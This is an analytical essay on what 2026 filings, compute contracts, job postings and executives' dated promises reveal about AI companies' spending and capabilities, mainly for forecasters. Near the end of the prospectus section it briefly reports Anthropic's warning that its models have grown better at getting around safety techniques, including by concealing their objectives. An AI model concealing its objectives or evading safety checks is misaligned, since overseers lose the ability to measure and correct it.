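In 2026 two private companies with large AI businesses published prospectuses before selling shares to the public. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, had bought xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February. SpaceX published its prospectus on May 20, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought*. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) followed on October 26. Both companies reported spending that outsiders had had to guess at, and described contracts for future computing capacity, which are more useful to a forecaster than past spending.

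### SpaceX's AI spending and its contract with Anthropic

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reports capital expenditure in its AI segment of $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Four quarters at that pace would come to about $31 billion, 2.4 times the 2025 total. AI's share of the company's capex also rose, from 61% to 76%. These figures are a better starting point for forecasters, but data center spending is uneven, so one quarter is a weak basis for a full-year estimate.

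In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a lower fee in May and June while the computing capacity came online. In return, Anthropic got the use of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, in SpaceX's Colossus and Colossus II data centers. The payments would total about $45 billion over three years, but after the first three months either company could cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic had therefore committed to only about six months of payments, or at most $7.5 billion.

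Anthropic published its own account of the deal 159 days after SpaceX did, although it had confidentially sent the SEC a draft prospectus on June 1. SpaceX probably had to describe the contract because it is worth $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Suppliers' filings are therefore worth reading for forecasters who want to know what a private AI developer is buying, especially when one contract is large relative to the supplier's revenue.

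The May terms implied payments of $3.75 billion in the third quarter. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says that SpaceX later reported $5.03 billion of third-quarter revenue from an unnamed "Customer B", which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If Bloomberg is right, a forecast based on the May filing would have been about 25% too low. That is a decent result, because a forecaster without the filing would have had no price to work from.

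The forecast was too low because the deal had grown. By October, Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX through 2029. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which it expected in December. That was more than double the monthly price in the May filing.

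The contract may also be evidence of Grok's value. SpaceX tells investors that the companies that add compute fastest will lead in AI, yet it rented hundreds of thousands of GPUs to a competitor. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* takes this as evidence that the data centers are worth more than the model, and describes the rented capacity as dormant. SpaceX says it has enough capacity for both the rental and its own models, and that it was training Grok-5 at Colossus II. The contract alone can't settle whether the data centers are worth more than Grok, but it is better evidence than the prospectus's vocabulary. Morningstar found that AI terms made up 47% of the language about specific business segments, while AI brought in only 6.7% of revenue, excluding advertising on the social network X.

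### Data centers in orbit

SpaceX wants to put AI computers on satellites, where they could run on nearly constant solar power. When Musk announced the purchase of xAI in February 2026, he estimated that space would be the cheapest place to generate AI compute within two to three years, a forecast that can be checked by early 2029.

SpaceX is more careful about timing in the prospectus. It writes that orbital data centers can "eventually" cost less than those on the ground, and that the timeline for its goal of launching 100 gigawatts of computing a year "may be difficult or impossible to determine".

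SpaceX is much less careful in describing its own abilities. It calls itself the only company capable of building orbital compute at scale and claims to have already solved the hardest part of developing the satellites. A few pages later, it warns that several of its plans, including orbital compute, rely on "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist".

SpaceX estimates that 100 gigawatts a year would require thousands of launches and about a million metric tons of cargo annually. By the end of March 2026, its Falcon rockets had carried a total of about 7,400 metric tons to orbit, so the annual goal is about 135 times that total. The economics also depend on Starship, which is still in testing, becoming fully reusable. Regulators would have to approve a constellation of up to a million satellites.

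Lawyers would attach warnings to any plan this ambitious, so the warnings alone are weak evidence that Musk's date is wrong. The conditions are more useful because a forecaster can check well before 2029 whether SpaceX is reusing Starship, how often it flies and whether regulators have approved the satellites. If most of these conditions are still unmet by early 2028, Musk's forecast will almost certainly fail.

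### What Anthropic spends on compute

Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, about 14 times what it was a year earlier. Its compute and infrastructure expense was $8.945 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That was 55% of revenue, down from 160% in 2025.

Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in the half-year on computing and infrastructure for research and development alone. This can't be right if the total for all purposes was $8.945 billion. The $9.7 billion may be the whole research and development budget, including salaries. Kahn puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion. If nearly all of that was compute, about $6.5 billion was left for research and everything else. A forecaster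 who used $9.7 billion would overestimate research compute by roughly 50%.

Anthropic's capex would have been an even worse guide. The company spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the half-year, because it rents nearly all its computers. At the end of June, it had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). Adding these leases to its suppliers' capex would count many of the same machines twice.

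### Why the totals range from $475 billion to $895 billion

In October Anthropic left the total value of its compute commitments blank, and others calculated their own totals. Kahn gave two. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gave a third, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put it at roughly $800 billion. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, had already broken down a total from a draft that surfaced six days before the public filing. Anthropic gave its own total in a November 2 amendment, which Rijo (2026) described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

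| Total | Source | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| $475 billion | Kahn | Cloud contracts with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX, Nscale and Lambda |
| $542–567 billion | Forlini | $417 billion of signed deals, plus $125–150 billion for extra capacity from 2028 to 2031 |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn | The cloud contracts plus chip leases |
| Up to $750 billion | Parekh | Cloud contracts, Broadcom chips and up to $150 billion of deals still in negotiation |
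| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amendment | Purchase commitments and leases signed as of and after September 30 |

The cloud total that Kahn describes as a minimum includes the maximum value of the SpaceX deal, which either side can cancel. The total includes $389.9 billion for the four largest suppliers, which matches the sum of Zinner's figures for Amazon ($110.0 billion), Google ($114.5 billion), Microsoft ($44.9 billion) and SpaceX (up to $120.5 billion). The minimum for Amazon, Google and Microsoft was $269.4 billion. It rose to $276.2 billion a week later, when Anthropic raised the Google figure, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026).

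Forlini's extra $125–150 billion is Anthropic's estimate of what it will pay for capacity that uses TPUs, Google's AI chips. Anthropic kept this estimate out of its table of contractual commitments because the cost depends on prices, delivery and how it deploys the chips. Forlini dates the other $417 billion to the end of 2025. That date is probably wrong, because Global Data Center Hub's figures for the end of 2025 are $54.6 billion of purchase commitments and $50.2 billion of leases that had not started.

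Mowshowitz's figure is close to the sum of three figures from Global Data Center Hub: $265.6 billion of purchase commitments at the end of June, the $321.4 billion of leases, and about $245 billion of later deals. The total is about $832 billion, but this may be too high because some of the filing's measures overlap.

Most of the gap between $475 billion and $895 billion therefore comes from differences in definition. If a forecaster put the October and November totals in one series, commitments would appear to nearly double in a week.

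None of these totals is an annual forecast, because the contracts run for between one and 20 years. The most useful figure in the amendment is the $69.8 billion of the total that Anthropic expects to pay in the 12 months after September 30, 2026. Its compute expense in the third quarter was $9.9 billion, so assuming no further growth gives about $39 billion for the same 12 months. Compute expense had been growing by about 70% a quarter, and extending that trend gives $176 billion.

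The contracts imply a figure between these two forecasts and narrow the range a lot. The comparison is rough because payments and expenses don't always fall in the same period. The $69.8 billion is probably closer to a minimum than to a central estimate, because Anthropic says it has underestimated its compute needs before, and in the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of expensive short-term capacity.

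### Oracle's unnamed customer

A year earlier, Oracle, a software company that also rents out data centers, had disclosed an even larger annual contract. It said in a filing on June 30, 2025 that it had signed a cloud deal worth more than $30 billion a year, starting in its 2028 fiscal year. Oracle did not name the customer, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle wins cloud contract expected to generate $30B+ in annual revenue* (2025).

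Oracle seems to have made the filing because of a staff meeting. Chief executive Safra Catz was going to tell colleagues about the contract that Monday, and Oracle put the news in a fair disclosure filing, according to RCR Wireless' *Oracle signs $30 billion-a-year cloud contract, amid explosive growth*. Without the meeting, investors might not have learned of the contract until the next earnings call.

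Analysts immediately began guessing who the customer was. In July 2025, news reports linked the contract to OpenAI, which announced that month that it would develop 4.5 gigawatts of data center capacity with Oracle. For the first few weeks, forecasters could therefore raise their estimates of the industry's total spending but couldn't attribute the increase to a particular developer.

Oracle's fiscal year begins on June 1, not April 1 as SiliconANGLE reports. Fiscal 2028 therefore runs from June 2027 to May 2028, and the outcome isn't known yet.

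### How much warning each deal gave

The table measures lead time from the day the terms became public to the day customers could use the capacity. The SpaceX deal has two rows because the companies expanded it.

| Deal | Agreed | Disclosed | Capacity running | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and Anthropic, original terms | May 2026 | May 20, 2026 | May and June 2026, full fee from July | None for the first machines, six weeks for the rest |
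| SpaceX and Anthropic, expanded terms | By October 2026 | October 26, 2026 | December 2026 (expected) | Five to nine weeks |
| Anthropic's future TPU capacity | By October 2026 | October 26, 2026 | 2028 to 2031 (expected) | 14 months to five years |
| Oracle and its unnamed customer | By June 30, 2025 | June 30, 2025 | From fiscal 2028 (expected) | At least 23 months |

Anthropic usually arranges compute 12 to 18 months before it becomes available, but the SpaceX deal gave much less warning because the GPUs were in data centers that were already running. The original deal moved existing capacity from one developer to another, so it should have changed forecasts of Anthropic's compute but not the industry's. The Oracle contract pointed to new construction, which takes longer and is less certain.

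By June 1, the public already knew that Anthropic had committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years and to buy several gigawatts' worth of capacity from Google and Broadcom, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The prospectus added exact minimums, end dates and exit terms for these deals.

### How firm the commitments are

The contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the firmest. Anthropic must pay the minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, and it can end the agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches them and fails to fix the problem. But the money is due only as the suppliers deliver, so a late data center would delay Anthropic's spending, as it did Microsoft's in the September quarter.

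About $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments may never be paid, because it can be cancelled or depends on conditions such as a supplier finding financing or a site. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, a cloud provider, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of this total before October 2027, so cancellations and unmet conditions would hardly affect a one-year forecast but could greatly change forecasts for 2028 and beyond.

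The initial periods of the expanded SpaceX agreements end in January and March 2027, after which either company can leave on 90 days' notice. Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop SpaceX first, because it is the most expensive supplier and Anthropic plans to replace short-term capacity with cheaper long-term contracts. That seems plausible, but it depends on the replacement capacity arriving. Musk wrote on X in October that lenders had almost stopped funding companies that depend on AI data centers. He has an interest in saying so, since SpaceX would benefit if its smaller rivals ran out of money. If he is right, though, Anthropic may have to keep the SpaceX agreements for longer.

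Anthropic also has to be able to pay the $895.4 billion, which is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It wrote in the prospectus that "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to generate the cash. But many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice.

Anthropic still looks able to make its payments over the next year. Mowshowitz calculates that it had $131 billion on hand, and the November share sale raised about $79 billion more for the company before fees. The total is three times what Anthropic expects to pay by September 2027. *Anthropic set to begin trading after pricing its stock at $83* (Ortutay, 2026) warns that the company will probably run through its cash quickly if it can't keep raising more. A forecaster can therefore treat the first year of payments as close to certain but should discount later years more heavily,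 particularly if revenue growth slows.

Prospectuses are also limited as a data source because a company publishes one only when it goes public. The quarterly reports that follow can be vaguer. SpaceX named Anthropic and gave the monthly price in its prospectus, but by the third quarter it was reporting revenue from "Customer B".

Companies can remove details from a prospectus before publishing it. Morningstar reports that an earlier draft of SpaceX's prospectus put the cost of its first two Colossus II clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. The public version describes construction costs only as "considerably lower" than benchmarks. The deleted figure appears to include construction but not chips. Morningstar uses it to calculate that Anthropic's payments would cover SpaceX's AI infrastructure spending in under a month, but SpaceX's AI capex over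 the five quarters to March 2026 was $20.5 billion, which would take more than 16 months of payments at the original price to cover.

Deleted passages can still become public, because a company that submits confidential drafts must publish all of them at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Comparing the drafts shows what a company decided not to emphasize, though not why. SpaceX may have deleted the construction cost because it was commercially sensitive or hard to verify, or because readers would misunderstand it.

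### Automated research and catastrophic risk

Anthropic's prospectus contains more about AI capabilities than the 10-Ks of ordinary companies. Mowshowitz interprets the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that produces better AI. On this reading, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Anthropic also writes that its models produce "a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research.

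In its November 2 amendment, Anthropic added a warning that, based on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safety measures as its models become more capable.

For someone forecasting capabilities, this is the most interesting sentence in either prospectus. It is specific to one company, refers to internal evidence that outsiders can't see, and was not in the version filed a week earlier. Cohen and colleagues found that changes like this in risk factors predicted later results. However, Anthropic's lawyers may just have noticed an omission, and a claim that AI is speeding up the company's research could also attract investors. The sentence has no date, and Anthropic judges for itself whether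 it has met the definition. A forecaster would have to turn it into a question with a deadline, such as whether Anthropic will announce by the end of June 2027 that it has crossed the threshold.

The warnings about catastrophe are more striking but less useful to a forecaster. Anthropic writes that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that no insurer may be able to cover the damage from a serious incident, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the AI warnings of 50 companies, and none had mentioned dangerous capabilities. But Anthropic has talked about these dangers for years, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Anthropic would almost certainly have included the warning whether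 or not its view of the risk had recently changed, so it should hardly change anyone's estimate.

Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating control of AI as a fairly ordinary problem. Nolan calls the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company about to go public. Both can be right, because Nolan is comparing the prospectus with those of other companies and Mowshowitz is comparing it with how serious the danger is.

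One safety warning is specific enough to check. Anthropic writes that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". If that happens, its later safety reports should contain weaker evidence or greater uncertainty about new models than about old ones.

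## Job postings at frontier AI companies

Unlike a prospectus, which a company publishes once, job postings change all year, and each one describes work the company wants done. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) used postings to infer what OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were planning. The main projects they identified were already public, so the postings mostly added details.

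### What the study counted

Denain and Hutcheson collected the open roles on the companies' hiring pages in early March 2026. They grouped the roles by function, such as sales or research, and read individual descriptions for clues about products. They don't explain their rules for sorting roles or where they got their figures for the previous year.

| Share of open roles | Anthropic, a year earlier | Anthropic, March 2026 | OpenAI, a year earlier | OpenAI, March 2026 |
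|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales and related roles | 17% | 31% | 18% | 28% |
| Part of these that helps customers adopt AI | 5% | 11% | 11% | 17% |
| Research | not given | 12% | not given | 7% |

The second row covers technical staff such as forward deployed engineers, who help customers build AI into their businesses. Classing these staff as engineers would have lowered OpenAI's sales share from 28% to 11%.

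Other counts show how much such choices matter. The newsletter article *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future* used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to sort the postings. The article put sales at about 40% of openings at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported no hardware or chip roles at OpenAI. It also predicted an OpenAI device because the company was hiring camera and connectivity engineers, so Claude Code had probably put those engineers in another category. An anonymous count from May 2026, *What frontier AI labs are actually building*, put OpenAI's sales share at 29%, close to Epoch's figure. But it found 60 hardware and chip roles, while Denain and Hutcheson had found 43 across chips, robots and a consumer device.

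### Grading the predictions

Denain and Hutcheson described what companies seemed to be working on but gave no deadlines. The table restates their main inferences about products and training as predictions. In the last four rows, "open" means that the prediction has not been graded, and a product may already exist.

| Prediction | Already public in early March 2026? | Grade in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
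| OpenAI will sell a portable device with a camera | Yes, including the camera | Open, with shipping due in 2027 |
| OpenAI will produce its own AI chip | Yes, since October 2025 | Confirmed in June 2026 |
| OpenAI will build robots | Yes, since 2024 | Open |
| DeepMind will develop glasses with voice control | Yes, Google showed prototypes in May 2025 | Open |
| DeepMind will build a humanoid robot with dexterous hands | Partly, through a partnership with the robot maker Apptronik | Open |
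| Anthropic will train models in realistic simulated environments | Yes, in general terms, from press reports in 2025 | Open |

OpenAI had 15 openings for its first device with the designer Jony Ive. One was for an engineer to build a camera system for a battery-powered portable product, another was for a researcher to run AI models on the device itself, and a third mentioned custom chips. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that the device would be a portable speaker with a camera and a rechargeable battery (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*).

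The camera had already been reported by March. MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) relayed The Information's report of it on February 20. The battery is a better candidate for an early clue because the posting was public about four months before Bloomberg's report, although someone else may have reported the battery in between.

Denain and Hutcheson took the three roles to be for a single device that runs AI on its own chip. They may be mistaken, because postings for several products can look like postings for one product with all their features. Gangwar's *Not just one* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that the company was working on a "family of devices". MacRumors' *OpenAI's First Devices* (2026) describes plans for a smartphone as well as the speaker.

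The postings also gave no release date. In an earlier court filing, OpenAI said that it would not ship the device before the end of February 2027, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026).

The first hardware OpenAI shipped was a keypad for programmers, which reached customers in July 2026. Nothing in the March study points to it. OpenAI built the keypad with Work Louder, a small keyboard maker, and may not have needed to advertise any jobs for it.

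The chip is the clearest success, but the postings gave forecasters no lead time. OpenAI had 21 chip-design openings, about 3% of its listings. OpenAI (2025) had announced in October, almost five months before the count, that it would design its own chips and that Broadcom would start installing them in the second half of 2026. OpenAI (2026) unveiled the first one, Jalapeño, on June 24 and said it had gone from design to production in nine months. The design was therefore probably well advanced by March, and people hired through those postings are more likely to work on later versions. In June OpenAI was still testing Jalapeño and planned to use it for customers' queries later in the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026).

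The other four predictions need more precise definitions before anyone can grade them fairly. OpenAI had seven robotics openings, and the descriptions mentioned training robots in simulation and expanding production, but not a product. DeepMind had only two openings for the glasses. If Google sells glasses that use DeepMind's software, a forecaster has to decide whether that counts. DeepMind's nine robotics openings are similarly ambiguous, because an engineer working on dexterous hands could be building a robot or writing software for a partner's.

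The effect of Anthropic's training environments is the hardest to check. These environments are simulated tasks in which a model practices and receives a score. Anthropic was hiring for one team that builds and buys large numbers of them and for another, called Universes, that makes very realistic ones for long tasks. The postings are strong evidence that Anthropic was investing in the method. But if its next model is better at long tasks, outsiders won't know how much of the improvement came from these teams.

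One of the six predictions has come true and none has clearly failed, but this is little evidence of how useful postings are. A prediction with no deadline can hardly fail, and a forecaster who had followed the news until the end of February could have made nearly all of these predictions without seeing a posting. The newsletter was also right that Anthropic's revenue would continue to surge, but extending the existing trend would have given the same forecast.

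### Whether postings lead or follow technology

Economists have studied the same question with far more data. *The diffusion of disruptive technologies* (Bloom, Hassan and colleagues, 2021) used patents, earnings calls and job postings to track the spread of 29 technologies through the US economy. *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024) later expanded the project to 1,286 technologies.

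They began with phrases that appeared in several US patents but did not exist before 1970, and used Wikipedia to remove phrases that did not describe technologies. They dated each technology's emergence to the first big acceleration in patents that mentioned it. Then they searched online job postings for the phrases and found 51 million from 2010 to 2019 that contained at least one. They used earnings calls from 2002 to 2019 to identify the technologies that executives and investors discussed most.

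Largely the same technologies stood out in all three sources. The 276 technologies with more than 100 mentions on earnings calls were 22% of the list, but they appeared in about 77% of the postings that mentioned any new technology. This is good evidence that companies hire for the technologies their executives talk about, but it doesn't show that the hiring comes first.

In this research, job postings mostly appear after a technology is invented and track how it spreads. In the year a technology emerges, about 57% of the jobs that mention it require a college degree. The share falls by 0.23 percentage points a year, so it is still about 50% three decades later. Jobs also spread slowly from the places that pioneered the technology. A measure of their geographic concentration falls by 18.5% in the first decade, and at that pace full dispersion would take more than 50 years.

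How early a job posting signals progress depends on the type of job. Kalyani and colleagues found that jobs in research, development and production long remain near the places that pioneered a technology, while less-skilled jobs that only use it spread faster. A posting for a chip designer can therefore appear before a product does, though after the company has decided to build it. A posting for an engineer who helps banks use an existing model is evidence of adoption. By this measure, the growth in sales and deployment roles at OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence of how widely people will use AI than of what the next models will be able to do.

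The study doesn't show how often a burst of hiring leads to a successful technology. Its list contains only technologies that appeared repeatedly in influential patents, so it probably leaves out many that companies hired for and then abandoned. A researcher would need data on those failures too to calculate a likelihood ratio.

### Why counts of openings mislead

Denain and Hutcheson note that a single "Research Engineer" job posting might produce one hire, ten hires or none. If a company hires ten researchers through one posting and ten salespeople through separate postings in ten cities, 91% of its postings are for sales, even though it hired equal numbers of each. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, measures employers' demand and current employment separately, so it doesn't count openings as staff.

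Roles that take longer to fill are also more likely to appear in a snapshot. Hannay (2026), who runs a job board for AI safety and model training roles, measured how long 500 postings stayed up. The median was 46 days overall, 19 days for roles in reinforcement learning and other training that follows a model's initial training, and 74 days for roles in human data, such as labeling. If a company posted one job of each kind every day, its hiring page would show roughly four human data jobs for every training job. The 12% and 7% research shares at Anthropic and OpenAI may therefore understate their research hiring. The same bias may have inflated xAI's count of 27 human data openings.

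Shares cause a further problem when a company grows quickly. Here is an invented company whose research share falls from 20% to 12%:

research openings, first year = 20% × 200 = 40

research openings, second year = 12% × 600 = 72

Research's share of openings has dropped by eight points, but the number of research openings has risen by 80%. Denain and Hutcheson's percentages alone can't show whether sales hiring has displaced research hiring or just grown faster.

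Readers can also read too much into a low count. The newsletter found only seven research postings at OpenAI and favored the explanation that the company had finished its research phase and was ready to ship products. But the Epoch study's figures imply that OpenAI had about 700 openings in March, of which about 49 (7%) were research roles. The counts may differ because of their dates or how the postings were sorted, and neither includes researchers OpenAI already employs.

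Some hiring happens without public job postings. OpenAI got much of its hardware team by buying Ive's startup, io, for $6.5 billion in 2025. Apple is now suing OpenAI for allegedly using former Apple employees to obtain hardware secrets. Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026) notes that the case could expose how both companies recruit and develop hardware. In October a judge ordered OpenAI to give Apple more information about its recruitment practices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026). If any of that information becomes public, it may reveal more about the device than the 15 postings did.

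A company can also advertise a secret project in vague terms. Anthropic's March listings included a product manager to create entirely new product categories, a description that could fit almost any product. Postings are hard to compare between companies because companies divide work differently. DeepMind advertises few sales jobs because Google sells its models, and companies without openings for data labelers may be paying contractors instead.

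### The storage engineers

In April 2025, *This Week in Jobs Data*, a newsletter from the job market data company LinkUp, read too much into OpenAI's job postings. It reported that OpenAI's demand for skills in "storage area networks", which connect servers to shared storage, had risen by over 500% in three years, and called this a "clear indication" that OpenAI planned to wean itself off data storage from Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

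But OpenAI was hiring more people for almost every kind of job. According to LinkUp's own figures, OpenAI's total listings had risen 98% in less than a year. If listings had doubled in each of the three years, they would have grown eightfold, and a sixfold increase in storage skills would mean that storage had become a smaller share of hiring. A growing AI company also needs people who understand storage whether it owns its data centers or rents them.

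Job postings for these skills are weak evidence that OpenAI is leaving Azure storage. Suppose there is a 90% chance that OpenAI would advertise for them if it were leaving and an 80% chance if it were staying. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125, so by Bayes' rule, someone who thought the two equally likely would raise the probability of leaving from 50% to only 53%.

OpenAI did use more cloud suppliers later, but LinkUp's inference deserves little credit for predicting that. OpenAI had already announced Stargate, a data center venture with Oracle and SoftBank, in January 2025, so the news was a better guide than the storage postings. OpenAI also didn't leave Microsoft's data centers altogether. When OpenAI unveiled its Jalapeño chips in 2026, DataCenterNews quoted a plan to deploy them "with Microsoft and other partners". That plan doesn't show where OpenAI stores its data, but it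 is a reason not to assume that a company changing suppliers has stopped using the old one.

### Postings as costly signals

The best argument for using postings is that companies have good reason not to fake them. An executive can easily praise robots on stage, but a company that advertises for robotics engineers it doesn't need will waste its recruiters' time and may lose the applicants it does want. *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026) argues that AI companies have to reveal which skills they need in order to find the right people. This applies best to technical requirements, because a company loses nothing by including a general statement about building the future.

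A job posting from ByteDance, TikTok's owner, is a much stronger example than LinkUp's. It sought an engineer to speed up the company's language models using CUDA and TensorRT-LLM, which are software for Nvidia chips. A company that did not run its models on Nvidia chips would have very little reason to ask for this, so the likelihood ratio is high. A second ByteDance posting gave preference to people who knew the Chinese chip lines Ascend and Cambricon. Together, the postings show that ByteDance was still using Nvidia chips and exploring alternatives, but they don't show how many chips of each kind it had.

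The Chinese study also checks job postings against revenue. Most of Z.ai's sales and marketing openings were for selling to businesses, and 73.7% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure. MiniMax mostly advertised marketing jobs and earned about 70% of its revenue from consumer products. Postings therefore seem to describe these companies' current businesses fairly accurately. But a forecaster could have learned the same from their financial reports, and the match doesn't show that postings reveal a change of strategy early.

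Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a daily archive of job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI, which makes a better test possible for those two companies. A researcher could use the archive to find every new kind of technical role, predict the product it implies before looking at what happened, and set a deadline of, say, 18 months. The researcher would then compare these predictions with a naive forecast based only on news and company announcements up to the day each role appeared.

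## Dated capability promises by company leaders

Executives often give dates for promised products in keynotes, livestreams, interviews and earnings calls, which job postings rarely do. A forecaster can grade the promise once the date has passed. The difficulty is usually in the wording, because a leader who never defined the promised ability can decide later whether the company has achieved it.

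### OpenAI's research intern

In a livestream on October 28, 2025, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said it was "plausible" that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a recap on X, covered in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, he wrote that the systems would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs and warned, "We may totally fail at this goal."

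OpenAI announced on September 6, 2026, that it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern, "according to our measurements". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as an AI system that can do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI did not say how many GPUs the intern uses, so outsiders cannot check that part of the goal.

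Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and published the grade. The criticism is fair, though OpenAI didn't invent the whole definition after the fact. In March 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, described an intern as a system that could be given tasks that would take a person "a few days", according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (2026). The September definition kept the length of the tasks but made the goal easier to reach by adding that the tasks would be well defined and that a human would direct the work.

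OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor in mid-August, the most quoted figure in the announcement. An agent-workday is eight hours of an AI agent's running time, so 3.1 of them are about 25 hours, or roughly one agent running day and night. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this three days of "research output", but the figure measures activity, not results. Six hours spent on a failed experiment count as much as six hours spent on a successful one. The figure therefore doesn't mean that each researcher gained the equivalent of three colleagues, a misreading that Jungco (2026) also warns about in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

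Success rates are a better test. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents completed the tasks researchers gave them. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI published estimates in November of how often agents succeeded with no intervention.

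| Time a person would need | Unaided success, March 2026 | Unaided success, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

A month after OpenAI declared success, its agents working alone still failed at about two-thirds of tasks that would take a person between half a day and a day. Agents succeeded unaided 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models. These results are consistent with OpenAI's definition of its goal, which allows human direction and sets no minimum success rate. But OpenAI would have missed a goal that required agents to complete half of all day-long tasks unaided.

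Even the improvement since March is hard to interpret, because researchers may have changed which tasks they give agents. Suppose agents succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones in both months. If easy tasks grew from 26% to 72% of the total, the overall success rate would rise from 23% to 46% without any improvement in the agents.

Evidence from outside OpenAI is more favorable. The evaluation group METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the longest task a model can complete at least half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts this at up to 27 hours for public models, or more than three workdays. METR's tasks have answers that evaluators can check, while a researcher's everyday requests are often vaguer. Whether OpenAI's claim about the intern holds therefore depends heavily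 on the words "well-defined". The claim looks right for tasks like METR's but overstated for the work OpenAI's researchers actually delegate.

Outsiders can also examine a company's records, which avoids relying on the company to assess itself. METR did this at Anthropic and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). METR thought that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. The public can't fully check that conclusion because Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative.

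### Ninety percent of whose code?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a much more precise forecast in a March 2025 interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank (transcript in The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He expected AI to be writing 90% of code in three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and said it might be writing essentially all of it in 12 months, or by March 2026. He did not make clear whose code he meant.

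| Whose code | When | AI's share | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the startups in one Y Combinator group | Winter 2025 | 95% or more | Y Combinator's chief executive |
| All code that reaches production | Autumn 2025 | 20–25% | Claude, citing industry surveys |
| Anthropic's | October 2025 | 90% | Amodei |
| One Anthropic engineer's | January 2026 | 100% | The engineer |
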